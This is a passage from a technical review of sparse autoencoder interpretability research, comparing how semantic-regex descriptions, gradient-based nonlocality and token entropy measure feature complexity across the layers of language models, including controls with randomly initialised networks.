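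The scores also suggest what kind of mistakes the descriptions make. According to Boggust and colleagues, a description that is too broad does badly on clarity, because much of the text that fits it won't activate the feature. A description that is too narrow does badly on detection and the three tests after it that use real passages. Semantic regexes kept up on clarity and fell behind on the others, so they were probably too narrow more often than too broad. This is some evidence against one explanation of the depth result, that GPT-4o-mini resorts to vague categories when it can't find a pattern in the later layers, which would increase the share of fields. Vague descriptions should have lowered clarity more than they did, but the scores are averages over all layers, so there could still be a problem in the late ones.

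Detection and fuzzing scores also have weaknesses. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 Small. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked was right on almost every item, and did better than the language models that had produced the stored scores. Boggust and colleagues marked the random passages in the same positions as the activating ones, which should prevent this shortcut. But their fuzzing comparison marked tokens above 30% of the feature's maximum activation for semantic regexes and above 60% for max-acts, so the two kinds of description weren't tested the same way.

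Yes-or-no tests also can't check whether a description captures what activates a feature *most*. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose showing the evaluator three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and asking it to rank them by activation using only the description. To compare this with older tests, they took 80 artificial features and wrote two explanations for each, one correct and one with medium and high activation swapped. Ranking favoured the correct explanation for all 80 features, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

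Faithfulness is the hardest of the scores to interpret. A semantic regex describes a feature's input side, but faithfulness tests its output side, so a perfect description could score badly if the two differ. The score also depends heavily on the judging model. On the project page, mean faithfulness for GPT-2 is 32% for max-acts and 21% for semantic regexes. In the entries labelled GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, these fall to 6% and 11%, which reverses the order. The entries don't cover exactly the same features, but such a large change suggests that the original gap is weak evidence about how the two kinds of description compare.

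### Can people use them?

Boggust and colleagues also ran a study with 24 AI experts from their own organisation. Each expert saw descriptions of six features, three in English and three as semantic regexes. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2 and subtracted the activation on the near miss from the activation on the other three. A large difference means the expert understood which phrases activate the feature and which only come close.

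Semantic regexes gave larger differences for 9 of the 12 features in the study. The English descriptions often contained details that misled people. One feature responds to forms of the phrase "expected to", but its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One expert relied on this detail and offered a near miss in which someone doesn't know the meaning of "expected to", but the feature still activated strongly. Every expert got it right with the semantic regex `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`.

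For two features, the English descriptions were much better. One of these features responds to days of the week within a full sentence. Its semantic regex was just `[:field days of the week:]`, so many people wrote only "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The English description mentioned specific events, so people wrote longer phrases. Because the semantic regex left out the need for a full sentence, its component count made the feature look simpler than it was.

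The researchers chose the 12 features by hand from those with good detection scores for both kinds of description, and say they meant the study to give qualitative insight rather than another estimate of reliability. The study is evidence against an old objection that people need special training to read structured descriptions. The experts had only a short introduction and one example, and they asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the structured ones. But nobody in the study judged how complex a feature was, so it didn't test whether people would agree with the component count.

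### What could create a false rise

A flaw in the procedure can create a false rise only if it gets worse with depth, and some flaws affect every layer equally. For instance, the four worked examples in the prompt have two components on average, which may lead GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of about that length. The same bias at every layer would move the whole curve up or down without giving it a slope.

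The number of components in a description may be an unreliable measure of complexity because the same pattern can have several valid descriptions. `[:field days of the week:]` has one component, but listing the seven days as symbols takes seven. Similarly, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` has two components, while `[:lexeme expect to:]` matches the same phrases with one, since a lexeme can be a phrase. The prompt asks GPT-4o-mini for as few components as possible, but nothing checks whether it has found the shortest description.

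Boggust and colleagues generated the descriptions repeatedly to see how much they vary. Semantic regexes came out identical in only 33.6% of the repeats, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the two English methods. Identical wording is a strict standard that short descriptions meet more easily, and the median semantic regex had 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts descriptions and 55 for token-act-pair descriptions. Two long English sentences can mean the same thing in different words, and two semantic regexes can differ in a word but have the same count.

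Random variation of this kind mostly cancels out in an average over 1,000 features. A systematic tendency to write longer descriptions for later layers would be a more serious problem. English has a name for days of the week, but not for many of the groupings that might be useful to a network. If later layers have more of these unnamed groupings, GPT-4o-mini will have to list their members or combine conditions, and the count will rise. It is debatable whether this should be considered complexity, since a feature that takes more explaining in English may be no harder for the model to compute.

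Polysemantic features are a bigger problem. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. An accurate description would be `[:symbol Socrates:]|[:symbol Los Angeles:]`, with a count of 2. A feature for ancient philosophers would be `[:field ancient philosophers:]`, with a count of 1. The count therefore ranks an accidental pairing of two names above a general category. Alternations became more common with depth, and the published curves don't separate alternations of related things, such as "and" and "or", from those of unrelated things. If SAEs leave more features polysemantic in the later layers, the average count would rise even if the features were no more abstract.

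The opposite error, a description with too few components, is also possible. If the ten strongest passages all happen to mention Socrates, the explainer gets no passages about Los Angeles, and its description will have one component. Boggust and colleagues used only the strongest passages, but Apple's package can also draw passages at random or from the whole range of activation. Rerunning the depth experiment with those settings would show how much the component count depends on how the passages are chosen.

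An SAE can also give a feature conditions that the underlying concept doesn't have. Zhang and Wang call one version of this *feature sharding*. For example, an SAE might learn several colour features instead of one, each writing nearly the same direction into the residual stream but firing in different contexts. Each description would then need a context as well as a field, even though the only concept is colour.

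They found a case like this in Pythia-160M, a small open model. One feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the features fired 316 and 57 times, but on the same token only 7 times. Yet their directions were similar (a cosine of 0.74, where 1 means identical), and adding either direction to the model's activity made the same word more likely in most of the prompts they tried. A semantic regex would record the difference in the features' inputs but not the similarity in their effects.

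A description can also leave out things that make a feature complex. The 32-token limit hides any dependence on text further back, and two features with the same semantic regex can depend on different amounts of context. This would tend to make deep features look too simple, and so understate the rise in complexity with depth. The averages also carry sampling error and count rare and common features equally. Boggust and colleagues don't include a random-network control, so the curves alone can't establish that training caused the rise.

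### Does a longer description mean a less interpretable feature?

Zhang and Wang measured the length of ordinary English feature descriptions across a very large collection of SAEs and found that it did not predict interpretability. This seems to weaken the case for learning anything from a description's length.

But "interpretability" here means how often an evaluator can rank three passages correctly by activation, given only the description. A complex feature can do well on this test. If "expressions of uncertainty" is a good description, an evaluator will rank passages correctly even though the feature is abstract. A polysemantic feature whose triggers are all simple words could do badly. So complex features could still need longer descriptions, even though description length showed no relationship with interpretability.

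The descriptions also varied little in average length, from 22.1 to 23.9 words across the groups of features that Zhang and Wang compared. They sorted features by how well the evaluator ranked their passages and by *dominance*, which is a feature's average share of the total activation on a token. Descriptions were longest on average for highly dominant features with poor ranking scores, and shortest for the least dominant features with good ones. One would expect this pattern if muddled features take a few more words to describe, but the difference is less than two words.

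English descriptions are similar in length partly because researchers specify the length. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a standard prompt for one or two sentences and an alternative prompt with a ten-word limit. An explainer told to write a sentence will write a full one even for a feature that fires on one word, so English word counts are nearly useless as a measure of complexity. This objection doesn't apply to semantic regexes, because their prompt calls for the fewest components and lets the length vary with the feature.

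The depth experiment provides no evidence that researchers understand features with short semantic regexes best, or that understanding gets worse with depth as the descriptions grow. The number of components in a description is a separate measure from its accuracy, and the published accuracy tables don't break the scores down by layer.

### Would another explainer give the same curve?

Boggust and colleagues say they can read a feature's complexity directly from its description, which is a semantic regex. They present this as an advantage because it lets researchers compare layers without training a probe for each question. But GPT-4o-mini writes the descriptions, so the measured complexity depends on how that model writes as well as on the feature.

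They address part of this worry. They argue that one model can serve as both explainer and evaluator because checking a description is usually easier than writing it, and because the evaluator doesn't see how the explainer reached its answer. They also repeated the accuracy tests on 520 GPT-2 features with GPT-4o in both roles. The scores for semantic regexes changed little, with detection going from 0.81 to 0.82 and purity from 0.68 to 0.74, and the comparison between methods was much the same.

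But this tests accuracy, and two explainers could write equally accurate descriptions of different lengths. A better check would use the design of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which gives two explainers the same passages and keeps the evaluator fixed. To check the depth result, researchers could give the same features to several explainers and plot a separate curve for each. If all the curves rose by similar amounts, tendencies specific to GPT-4o-mini would be an unlikely cause.

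Boggust and colleagues paid about $0.0002 per semantic regex with GPT-4o-mini and $0.0034 with GPT-4o. At those prices, describing 26,000 features, enough for one of the Gemma curves, would cost about $5 or $89.

Boggust and colleagues also expect to add or alter components of the grammar as researchers learn more about features, and they suggest that other structured languages could distinguish the input side from the output side. But every change to the grammar changes the unit of measurement. If a future version had a single component for "place and date of birth", the "born" feature's count would drop from 3 to 1 without any change in the model. Component counts are therefore comparable between layers only when the grammar, the prompt and the explainer stay the same, as they did in the depth experiment.

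## How much of the preceding text does a feature depend on?

The component counts came from passages of up to 32 tokens, so they miss any dependence on text further back. To measure contextual reach directly, researchers edit the text and record how the feature's activation changes. This doesn't require a description of the feature, or a second language model to write one.

### Deleting the earlier text

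Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Neuron to Graph*. They studied neurons, not SAE features, in a small six-layer model with 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. For each neuron, they took training passages that activated it strongly and found the token with the highest activation in each. They then deleted all the text before that token and put it back one token at a time, nearest first, until the activation was at least half its original value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "bank" in "we rowed slowly to the river bank". If the activation is 2 on "bank" alone and 7 on "river bank", the neuron needs one token of context.

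To compare layers, they plotted activation against how much of the preceding text remained and averaged the curves of 100 neurons per layer. The average curve was shallower in later layers, so neurons there typically needed much more text to respond fully.

The curves for single neurons were less smooth. One neuron in layer 4 responded to the phrase "category: reptiles", and its activation jumped again whenever the restored text grew to include the fragment "idae", as in Gekkonidae, the scientific name for geckos. So a smooth average can come from neurons that each depend on a few particular words at different distances.

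Foote and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron's responses from the current token alone, using a table of the tokens that had activated it. When the table predicted a response, it was right 45% of the time in layer 0 and 20% in layer 5. This fits the curves, since the current token should be a worse predictor for neurons that depend on more context.

Deleting text removes context, but the remaining text may also start mid-sentence, and its tokens have new positions. Either change could lower the activation. Swapping words is a gentler method, which Skrill and Norman-Haignere used in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows to structure-yoked …* (2023) to estimate reach. They report that the influence of earlier words shifts from exponential decay to a power law. Under exponential decay that halves a word's influence every five tokens,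 the influence falls to 1/1,024 of its original strength after 50 tokens. Under a power law in which influence is proportional to 1/distance, a word 50 tokens back still has 1/50 of the influence of the adjacent word.

### From gradients to bits

Feature nonlocality, the measure that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces deletions and swaps with calculus. Suppose a feature has activation z on the last of T tokens, and xₜ is the vector for token t before the first layer. The gradient ∂z/∂xₜ lists how fast z changes as each number in that vector changes. Squaring these rates and adding them up gives the token's influence:

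J(t) = ‖∂z/∂xₜ‖²

Dividing by the total influence of all the tokens turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

p(t) = J(t) / Σₛ J(s)

The nonlocality is the entropy of the shares, in bits:

H = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here are some simple cases:

| How the influence is distributed | Calculation | Nonlocality |
|---|---|---|
| All on one token | log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
| Evenly on 8 tokens | log₂ 8 | 3 bits |
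| Half on one token, half spread evenly over 32 others | ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 64 | 3.5 bits |
| Evenly on 32 tokens | log₂ 32 | 5 bits |
| Evenly on 128 tokens | log₂ 128 | 7 bits |

Most published values use 128 tokens of text, so the maximum is 7 bits. Raising 2 to the power of a value converts it back into a number of tokens. A feature with 3.5 bits has the same entropy as one that depends equally on about 11 tokens.

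Lin and colleagues normally calculate a feature's value by averaging H over the 32 passages where the feature activates most strongly. They exclude the first token of each passage because models tend to attend heavily to it, whatever the token is. This choice shifts all the values, so nonlocality is only comparable between studies that follow the same convention.

The formula ignores distance. A feature that depends entirely on one token 100 positions back scores 0 bits, just like a feature that depends only on the current token. The truncation test would distinguish them, since the first would need 100 tokens of context and the second none. The formula also discards the total amount of influence, so a feature that barely reacts to changes in the text can have the same nonlocality as one that reacts strongly.

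One limitation of gradients is that they describe the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, while real texts differ by whole words. Evidence from image models suggests that this can matter. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) ranked the patches of an image by their influence on a feature, added them to a blank image in that order, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. Rankings from a method designed for attention layers worked better than rankings from plain gradients. Nonlocality depends only on how the influence is spread, not on the exact ranking, so it may be less affected. Swapping words in the text and measuring the same features would show whether it is.

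### Where real features fall

These are some features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with their automated descriptions:

| Description | Nonlocality (bits) | Equivalent number of equally influential tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People named Robert | 0.98 | 2 |
| Quality, reliability or suitability | 1.50 | 3 |
| When events happen relative to each other | 3.01 | 8 |
| Clauses that add information, such as relative clauses | 3.11 | 9 |
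| Conditional language and uncertainty | 5.09 | 34 |
| Competition and achievements | 5.10 | 34 |

The "Robert" detector scores above 0 because other tokens have a little influence on it. If 88% of the influence came from one token and the other 12% were spread evenly over 16 tokens, the nonlocality would be about 1 bit. So a value near 1 can mean that one token dominates, rather than that two tokens matter equally.

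The uncertainty feature shows that the 32-token limit on explainers matters in practice. A feature that depends on only 32 tokens can't have a value above 5 bits. The uncertainty feature's value is 5.09 bits, so it must depend at least slightly on text that the explainer never receives.

### The rise and the plateau

Only attention moves information between tokens, so nonlocality is 0 bits before the first layer. Some increase is therefore inevitable, and the interesting question is how many layers it continues for.

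Lin and colleagues measured mean nonlocality in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text. It rose through the early layers and levelled off at around layers 13 to 16, a relative depth of 0.52 to 0.64. They found the same pattern in other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For the three largest models, they repeated the measurements on Wikipedia articles, school maths problems and Python code. The three curves for each model nearly coincided, with the maths problems slightly higher and the code slightly lower.

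In Gemma-2-2B, the whole residual stream vector followed broadly the same pattern across layers as the features. The calculation for the whole vector doesn't use an SAE, so the pattern probably doesn't come from a peculiarity of the dictionaries. But this doesn't show that the model learned the pattern, since attention mixes tokens together even before training. Lin and colleagues call the pattern "suggestive, although not conclusive" evidence that later layers handle more contextual and semantic information.

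The plateau differs from the component counts of semantic regexes, which kept rising across the layers. Features in later layers can apparently have longer descriptions without depending on more of the preceding text. One possible explanation is that later layers combine information that earlier layers have already gathered.

An experiment in *MicroLens* (2026) is consistent with this. The model answered "Moscow" to a prompt about Russia. Replacing the vector for "Russia" with the corresponding vector from a similar prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" when the replacement was made at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow", because later tokens already carried the information they needed. If such transfers are mostly finished by a certain layer, the remaining layers have little new context to collect. But the experiment tracks only a few words, and its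 transfer happens at a particular layer of one model, so it is at most a tentative explanation for a plateau in the averages of many models.

The plateau could also be an artefact of short passages. The layer-by-layer plot for Gemma-2-2B used 64-token windows, which limit nonlocality to 6 bits, so features close to that limit could not rise much further. Lin and colleagues tested this by taking one long educational document and varying the amount of text from a few tokens to a few thousand. If a feature depended equally on all the available text, its nonlocality would grow by 1 bit with every doubling of the text. In both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, nonlocality grew at first and then settled well below the limit set by the text's length, at levels that differed between features by several bits. This makes it less likely that the short windows caused the plateau, although one document is a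 small sample.

In vision models, features that depend on distant parts of the input also become more common with depth. Han and colleagues manually checked the first 100 SAE features in each layer of an image model and counted those that activated most strongly away from the parts of the image that caused the activation. One feature, "despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but was caused by spilled pills and a frowning face together. Such features were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The researchers acknowledge that their judgments were subjective. Their count also measures displacement, which nonlocality doesn't take into account.

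Features in later layers can depend on more text even while the model's next-word prediction depends increasingly on the last few words. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) calculates how much each word in a ten-word window contributes to the model's prediction through each layer. In all the models tested, the most recent words contributed much more than earlier ones, and the gap grew with depth. This is compatible with the rise in nonlocality because a ten-word window is too short to show whether a layer uses the text from 50 words ago. The measure also tracks only contributions to the prediction, whereas nonlocality concerns whatever activates a feature, even one with little effect on the next word.

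### Does a feature keep its reach on other texts?

If nonlocality is a property of a feature, features with high nonlocality on Wikipedia should also have high nonlocality on code. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features per layer by nonlocality on each of the three corpora and calculated Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlations between pairs of corpora ranged from 0.853 to 0.918 at layer 5, but only from 0.710 to 0.734 at layer 20.

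Some disagreement is inevitable because each value is an average over a limited number of passages. To estimate how much, they split each feature's passages in half within a corpus and compared the two rankings. This gives a ceiling, the correlation they would expect between corpora if the text type made no difference. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling corrects for the noise. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average correlation is 0.723 and the ceiling is 0.890, so the corrected value is 0.723 / 0.890 = 0.812. Here are the corrected correlations for three models, with the observed ones in brackets:

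| Model | Early layer (relative depth about 0.2) | Middle layer (about 0.5) | Late layer (about 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.894 (0.877) | 0.841 (0.802) | 0.812 (0.723) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.803 (0.773) | 0.776 (0.710) | 0.754 (0.669) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.673 (0.606) | 0.531 (0.404) | 0.560 (0.441) |

The rankings are fairly stable in Gemma and Qwen but much less so in Llama-3-8B. At its middle layer, even the corrected correlation is only 0.531, so many features that rank high on one kind of text must rank considerably lower on another. For this model, it would be safer to report a feature's nonlocality together with the corpus it was measured on. The 2,000 features had to be active often enough on all three corpora, which excludes any feature that responds only to, say, Python code.

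The layer averages are more stable than the values for single features. In the three largest models, the depth curves nearly coincided on all the corpora. A layer's average can stay the same even if its features swap values.

### Can a few words switch a feature on?

Long reach would be a more useful sign of abstraction if it agreed with tests that manipulate words and meaning directly. Ma and colleagues ran two such tests in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They were checking a common way of finding reasoning features, which is to compare a feature's activations on worked-out reasoning and on ordinary text. Written reasoning contains many stock words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects one of these words would count as a reasoning feature by this method.

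For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference between the two kinds of text. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few of them into passages of ordinary web text. They expressed the effect as Cohen's d, the change in average activation divided by the typical spread of activations:

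d = (mean with inserted words − mean without) / pooled standard deviation

If the mean activation rises from 1 to 3 and the standard deviation is 2, then d = 1. Ma and colleagues call a feature *token-driven* if d is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5, provided the effect is statistically significant. They call the rest *context-dependent*.

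Across 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were token-driven, counting weak effects. In the 14 combinations in the main results, an average of 44% were token-driven in the full sense and 26% were context-dependent. The procedure is biased towards finding an effect because it tries several ways of inserting the words and keeps the largest result. Even so, a rise of 0.8 standard deviations from a few inserted words is hard to reconcile with the idea that a feature detects reasoning.

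The context-dependent features were then put through a harder test. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated a hypothesis about what each feature responds to and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was ordinary text that activated the feature to more than half of its maximum activation on the reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that kept the meaning but brought the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

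This standard is intentionally strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature could fail even if it was a useful but imperfect detector. Ma and colleagues also point out that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, in which case a search for a single reasoning feature would find nothing.

SAEs may favour word detectors, for a reason Ma and colleagues work out in a simplified model. Suppose reasoning text always adds the same cue of size 1 along one direction, plus a variable part of the same total size spread randomly over 100 other directions. The sparsity penalty λ subtracts λ/2 from the size of each component and sets any component smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. The components of the variable part are typically around 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so on average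 their combined squared size falls to less than 6% of what it was. The SAE would record the cue and lose most of the variation, even if both were equally important in the model. Real SAEs are more complicated, but this is a reason not to conclude from the injection results that the model itself has only word detectors.

### How closely nonlocality agrees with these tests

Lin and colleagues repeated the injection experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, and got nearly the same classification as the original study. They then calculated each feature's nonlocality and found that, across four layers, features with higher nonlocality tended to be harder to activate with inserted words, with correlations from −0.39 to −0.46. A randomly chosen context-dependent feature had higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73% to 84% of the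 time, depending on the layer.

The gap between the two groups is small in absolute terms. At layer 19, token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits and context-dependent ones 4.68, or about 21 and 26 equally influential tokens. The largest gap, at layer 10, was 4.03 bits against 4.57. So a feature can depend on about 20 tokens by this measure and still activate when someone inserts a few of the words most associated with it. No threshold on this measure separates the two groups.

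Their paraphrase test is an adaptation of the one with Gemini. For each passage, they recorded a feature's activation on the original text, on a paraphrase, on the same tokens in a random order, and on an unrelated text. The unrelated text provides a baseline, and *retention* is the fraction of the original activation above that baseline that survives:

R = (new activation − baseline) / (original activation − baseline)

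The feature's score is its median retention under paraphrase minus its median retention under shuffling. Suppose the original activation is 10 and the baseline is 0. If the activation is 6 on the paraphrase and 2 on the shuffled text, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the feature depends more on the meaning than on the particular words. A pure word detector should have a negative score, since shuffling keeps every word and paraphrasing replaces many of them.

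The rank correlation between this score and nonlocality was 0.27 over 96 features, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). Squaring the correlation shows that one ranking accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other, compared with at most 21% for the injection test. Both tests used a single model and features already selected for their association with reasoning, so they don't establish how well nonlocality would separate word detectors from other features in Gemma or in a random sample.

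Nonlocality at least measures something different from how strongly a feature activates on particular words. *ReasonScore*, an existing method, rates features by how strongly they activate on a set of reasoning words. Its correlation with nonlocality over 98 features was −0.214, so choosing features by their vocabulary won't tend to select those that depend on more of the preceding text.

### Similar descriptions, different reach

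If reach were the same thing as abstraction, features with nearly the same meaning should have similar values. To check this, Lin and colleagues took features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and looked for others with the most similar automated descriptions. Among them were these:

| Automated description | Nonlocality (bits) |
|---|---|
| "conditional language and uncertainty expressions" | 5.09 |
| "conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty or potential outcomes" | 3.36 |
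| "conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty" | 3.20 |
| "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes" | 1.44 |
| "references to specific individuals or names" | 4.76 |
| "references to specific individuals or names" | 3.62 |

The four features for uncertainty vary from the equivalent of three tokens to 34, which covers most of the range for features in this layer, yet the same semantic regex could describe all four. The two features for names have identical descriptions but differ by more than one bit.

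This has two possible explanations. The descriptions may be too crude, so that the feature with 1.44 bits detects a few words like "might" and only the one with 5.09 bits responds to doubt in general. In that case, nonlocality captures a difference that is missing from the explainer's descriptions. Or the features may represent much the same thing but need different amounts of text to detect it, because some passages express doubt in one word and others over several sentences. Nonlocality would then reflect how the idea is expressed and be a poor guide to how abstract it is. The values alone can't distinguish these cases, but the injection test could help by showing which of the four features respond to isolated words.

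Features that write similar directions into the residual stream tended to have similar nonlocality, even when their topics seemed unrelated. The features closest in direction to the "Robert" detector included one for the word "once" (1.50 bits) and one for terms about smoking (1.81 bits). One of those closest to the uncertainty feature was about medical procedures (5.30 bits). Lin and colleagues speculate that the residual stream may be organised partly by nonlocality, but they examined the neighbours of only six features in one layer, which is limited evidence for such a general idea.

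A feature can also depend on distant text without being abstract. One that simply counted how many of the previous 50 tokens were digits, weighting each token equally, would have a nonlocality of log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, which is higher than the uncertainty feature's. Language models have components suited to such counting even in their first layer. According to the LessWrong post *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, six attention heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer together approximate an unordered collection of the previous 50 or so tokens.

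Features that depend on little preceding text also remain common well past the middle of a model. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the features in one of GPT-2's dictionaries, at layer 8 (of layers 0 to 11), can activate on one token alone. Some of these features may respond more strongly in the right context, so 76% is an upper limit on the share that depend only on a single token. A minority of the features didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and their behaviour looked more semantic.

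A feature that depends on little preceding text can still be important. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the damage from removing single-token features, which respond to one vocabulary item, with that from removing other features of similar strength. Removing the single-token features did more harm, even among the most weakly active quarter of features. The effect sizes imply that removing a randomly chosen single-token feature would do more damage than removing a randomly chosen control feature about 64% to 72% of the time.

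Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that a published method had selected for a safety effect and found that 21 were position markers with a nonlocality of zero. They also amplified features while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved maths problems. Amplifying the fifth of features with the highest nonlocality raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.1%, but amplifying the lowest fifth raised it to 90.3%, and a random selection raised it to 90.1%. In two other models, amplifying high-nonlocality features brought no real improvement. How much text a feature depends on therefore gives little indication of how it will affect the model's output.

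## Is the rise learned, or produced by the measuring tools?

Features in later layers tend to have longer descriptions and to depend on more of the preceding text, at least up to the middle of the model. Training may have taught the model to build more complex features, but the architecture or the SAE could also produce the rise. Attention mixes information between tokens even in an untrained model, and the features come from an SAE whose width, sparsity and random seed the researchers chose. To tell these causes apart, researchers can repeat a measurement on a model with random weights, or with a different SAE. The most useful results so far use token entropy, which doesn't require written descriptions or gradients.

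### How many words activate a feature?

Let q(v) be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on vocabulary item v. Then

token entropy = −Σ q(v) log₂ q(v)

This is the same formula as for nonlocality, except that the sum runs over items in the vocabulary instead of positions in the text. The "Robert" detector fires on one item, so its token entropy is 0 bits. Here is an invented example for an uncertainty feature:

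| Vocabulary item | Times active | Total activation | Share of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" | 2 | 8 | 1/2 |
| "might" | 2 | 4 | 1/4 |
| "perhaps" | 2 | 2 | 1/8 |
| "possibly" | 2 | 2 | 1/8 |

The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, the same as for about 3.4 equally important items. A simpler version counts only how often the feature is active, not how strongly. Each item then has a share of 1/4, and the entropy is 2 bits, so values from the two versions aren't comparable.

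A feature can have high token entropy without being abstract. One that fires equally on "run", "runs", "ran" and "running" also scores 2 bits, and one that fires on random tokens would score higher than any useful feature. Complex features can also have low token entropy. For example, the context-specific detectors for the letter P score 0 bits.

### A model of medical records

Most studies publish depth trends only as curves, but Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, give figures for two layers. Their model, FlatASCEND, reads a patient's history as a sequence of coded events and predicts what happens next. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features at ten points in the model, numbered 0 to 9, and compared layer 0 with layer 6 on outpatient records:

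| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to only one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Mean number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one clinical category, such as medications | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Most of the broadening happened within categories, since 92.2% of the features at layer 6 still had more than half of their activations in a single category. In a similar model of intensive-care records, one feature at layer 6 responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination patients on ventilators often receive for sedation.

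The number of token types is a cruder measure than token entropy, because a single weak activation counts as much as a thousand strong ones. If a feature had 99% of its activation on one token type and the rest spread evenly over 29 others, it would count as responding to 30, but its token entropy would be only 0.13 bits. Some increase in the number of token types from layer 0 is also inevitable, as it is for nonlocality.

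FlatASCEND has 14.5 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma-2-2B. Its tokens are codes such as "LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5", a high result on a heart test, so it doesn't have to distinguish "may" the verb from "May" the month, and it has no grammar to learn. The result suggests that features can broaden with depth outside language, but it's weak evidence about how much they broaden in a language model.

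### The same measurement on a random network

To find out what training contributes, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step 0:** the model's weights as they were before training began.
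- **Re-randomised:** random weights with the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices. One variant also randomises the embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with, and another keeps the trained ones.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random starting vector for every token each time it occurs. Two occurrences of "Robert" then have nothing in common.

The researchers generated descriptions for 100 features per SAE using Paulo and colleagues' pipeline and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one, so the scores seem to be less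 reliable for this purpose in larger models.

A random network can have interpretable features because it still processes the same word in a similar way each time. Suppose a token's vector is a sum of a few feature directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the activations z₁ and z₂ are the same, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers are more complicated than one matrix. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random layers preserve this sparse structure and some evidence that they add to it, but did not determine which effect matters more.

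Their sample of features also shows how a word detector can get an abstract description. In a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, the strongest examples for one feature at layer 12 all had the word "small" marked. The explainer described the feature as adjectives of size, or nouns for things described by their size. At layer 20, the strongest examples for another feature came from Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and the explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Boggust and colleagues' prompt starts from the marked tokens, which should make such descriptions less likely.

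Token entropy did differ between the trained and randomised versions. It increased across the layers of the trained models, but in the randomised ones it was generally lower and didn't show the same increase. (Heap and colleagues plot these results but don't give the values.) The noise control had high token entropy throughout, which confirms that a high value alone isn't evidence of abstraction.

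Comparing individual features is more informative. In the randomised models, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse descriptions, as one would expect if they responded to unrelated words. The trained models also had features that fired on a wide variety of tokens and had accurate descriptions. These features respond to many different words that have something in common, and they are the study's best evidence that training produces more abstract features.

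So features in later layers of trained Pythia models respond to a greater variety of tokens, and the architecture alone doesn't cause this. The other depth trends need their own controls. Attention could make nonlocality rise with depth even without training, and the component counts of semantic regexes could rise if descriptions became less accurate in later layers. Fuzzing and detection scores did get worse in later layers of the three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, but not in the one with 1 billion.

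### Random parts inside the SAE

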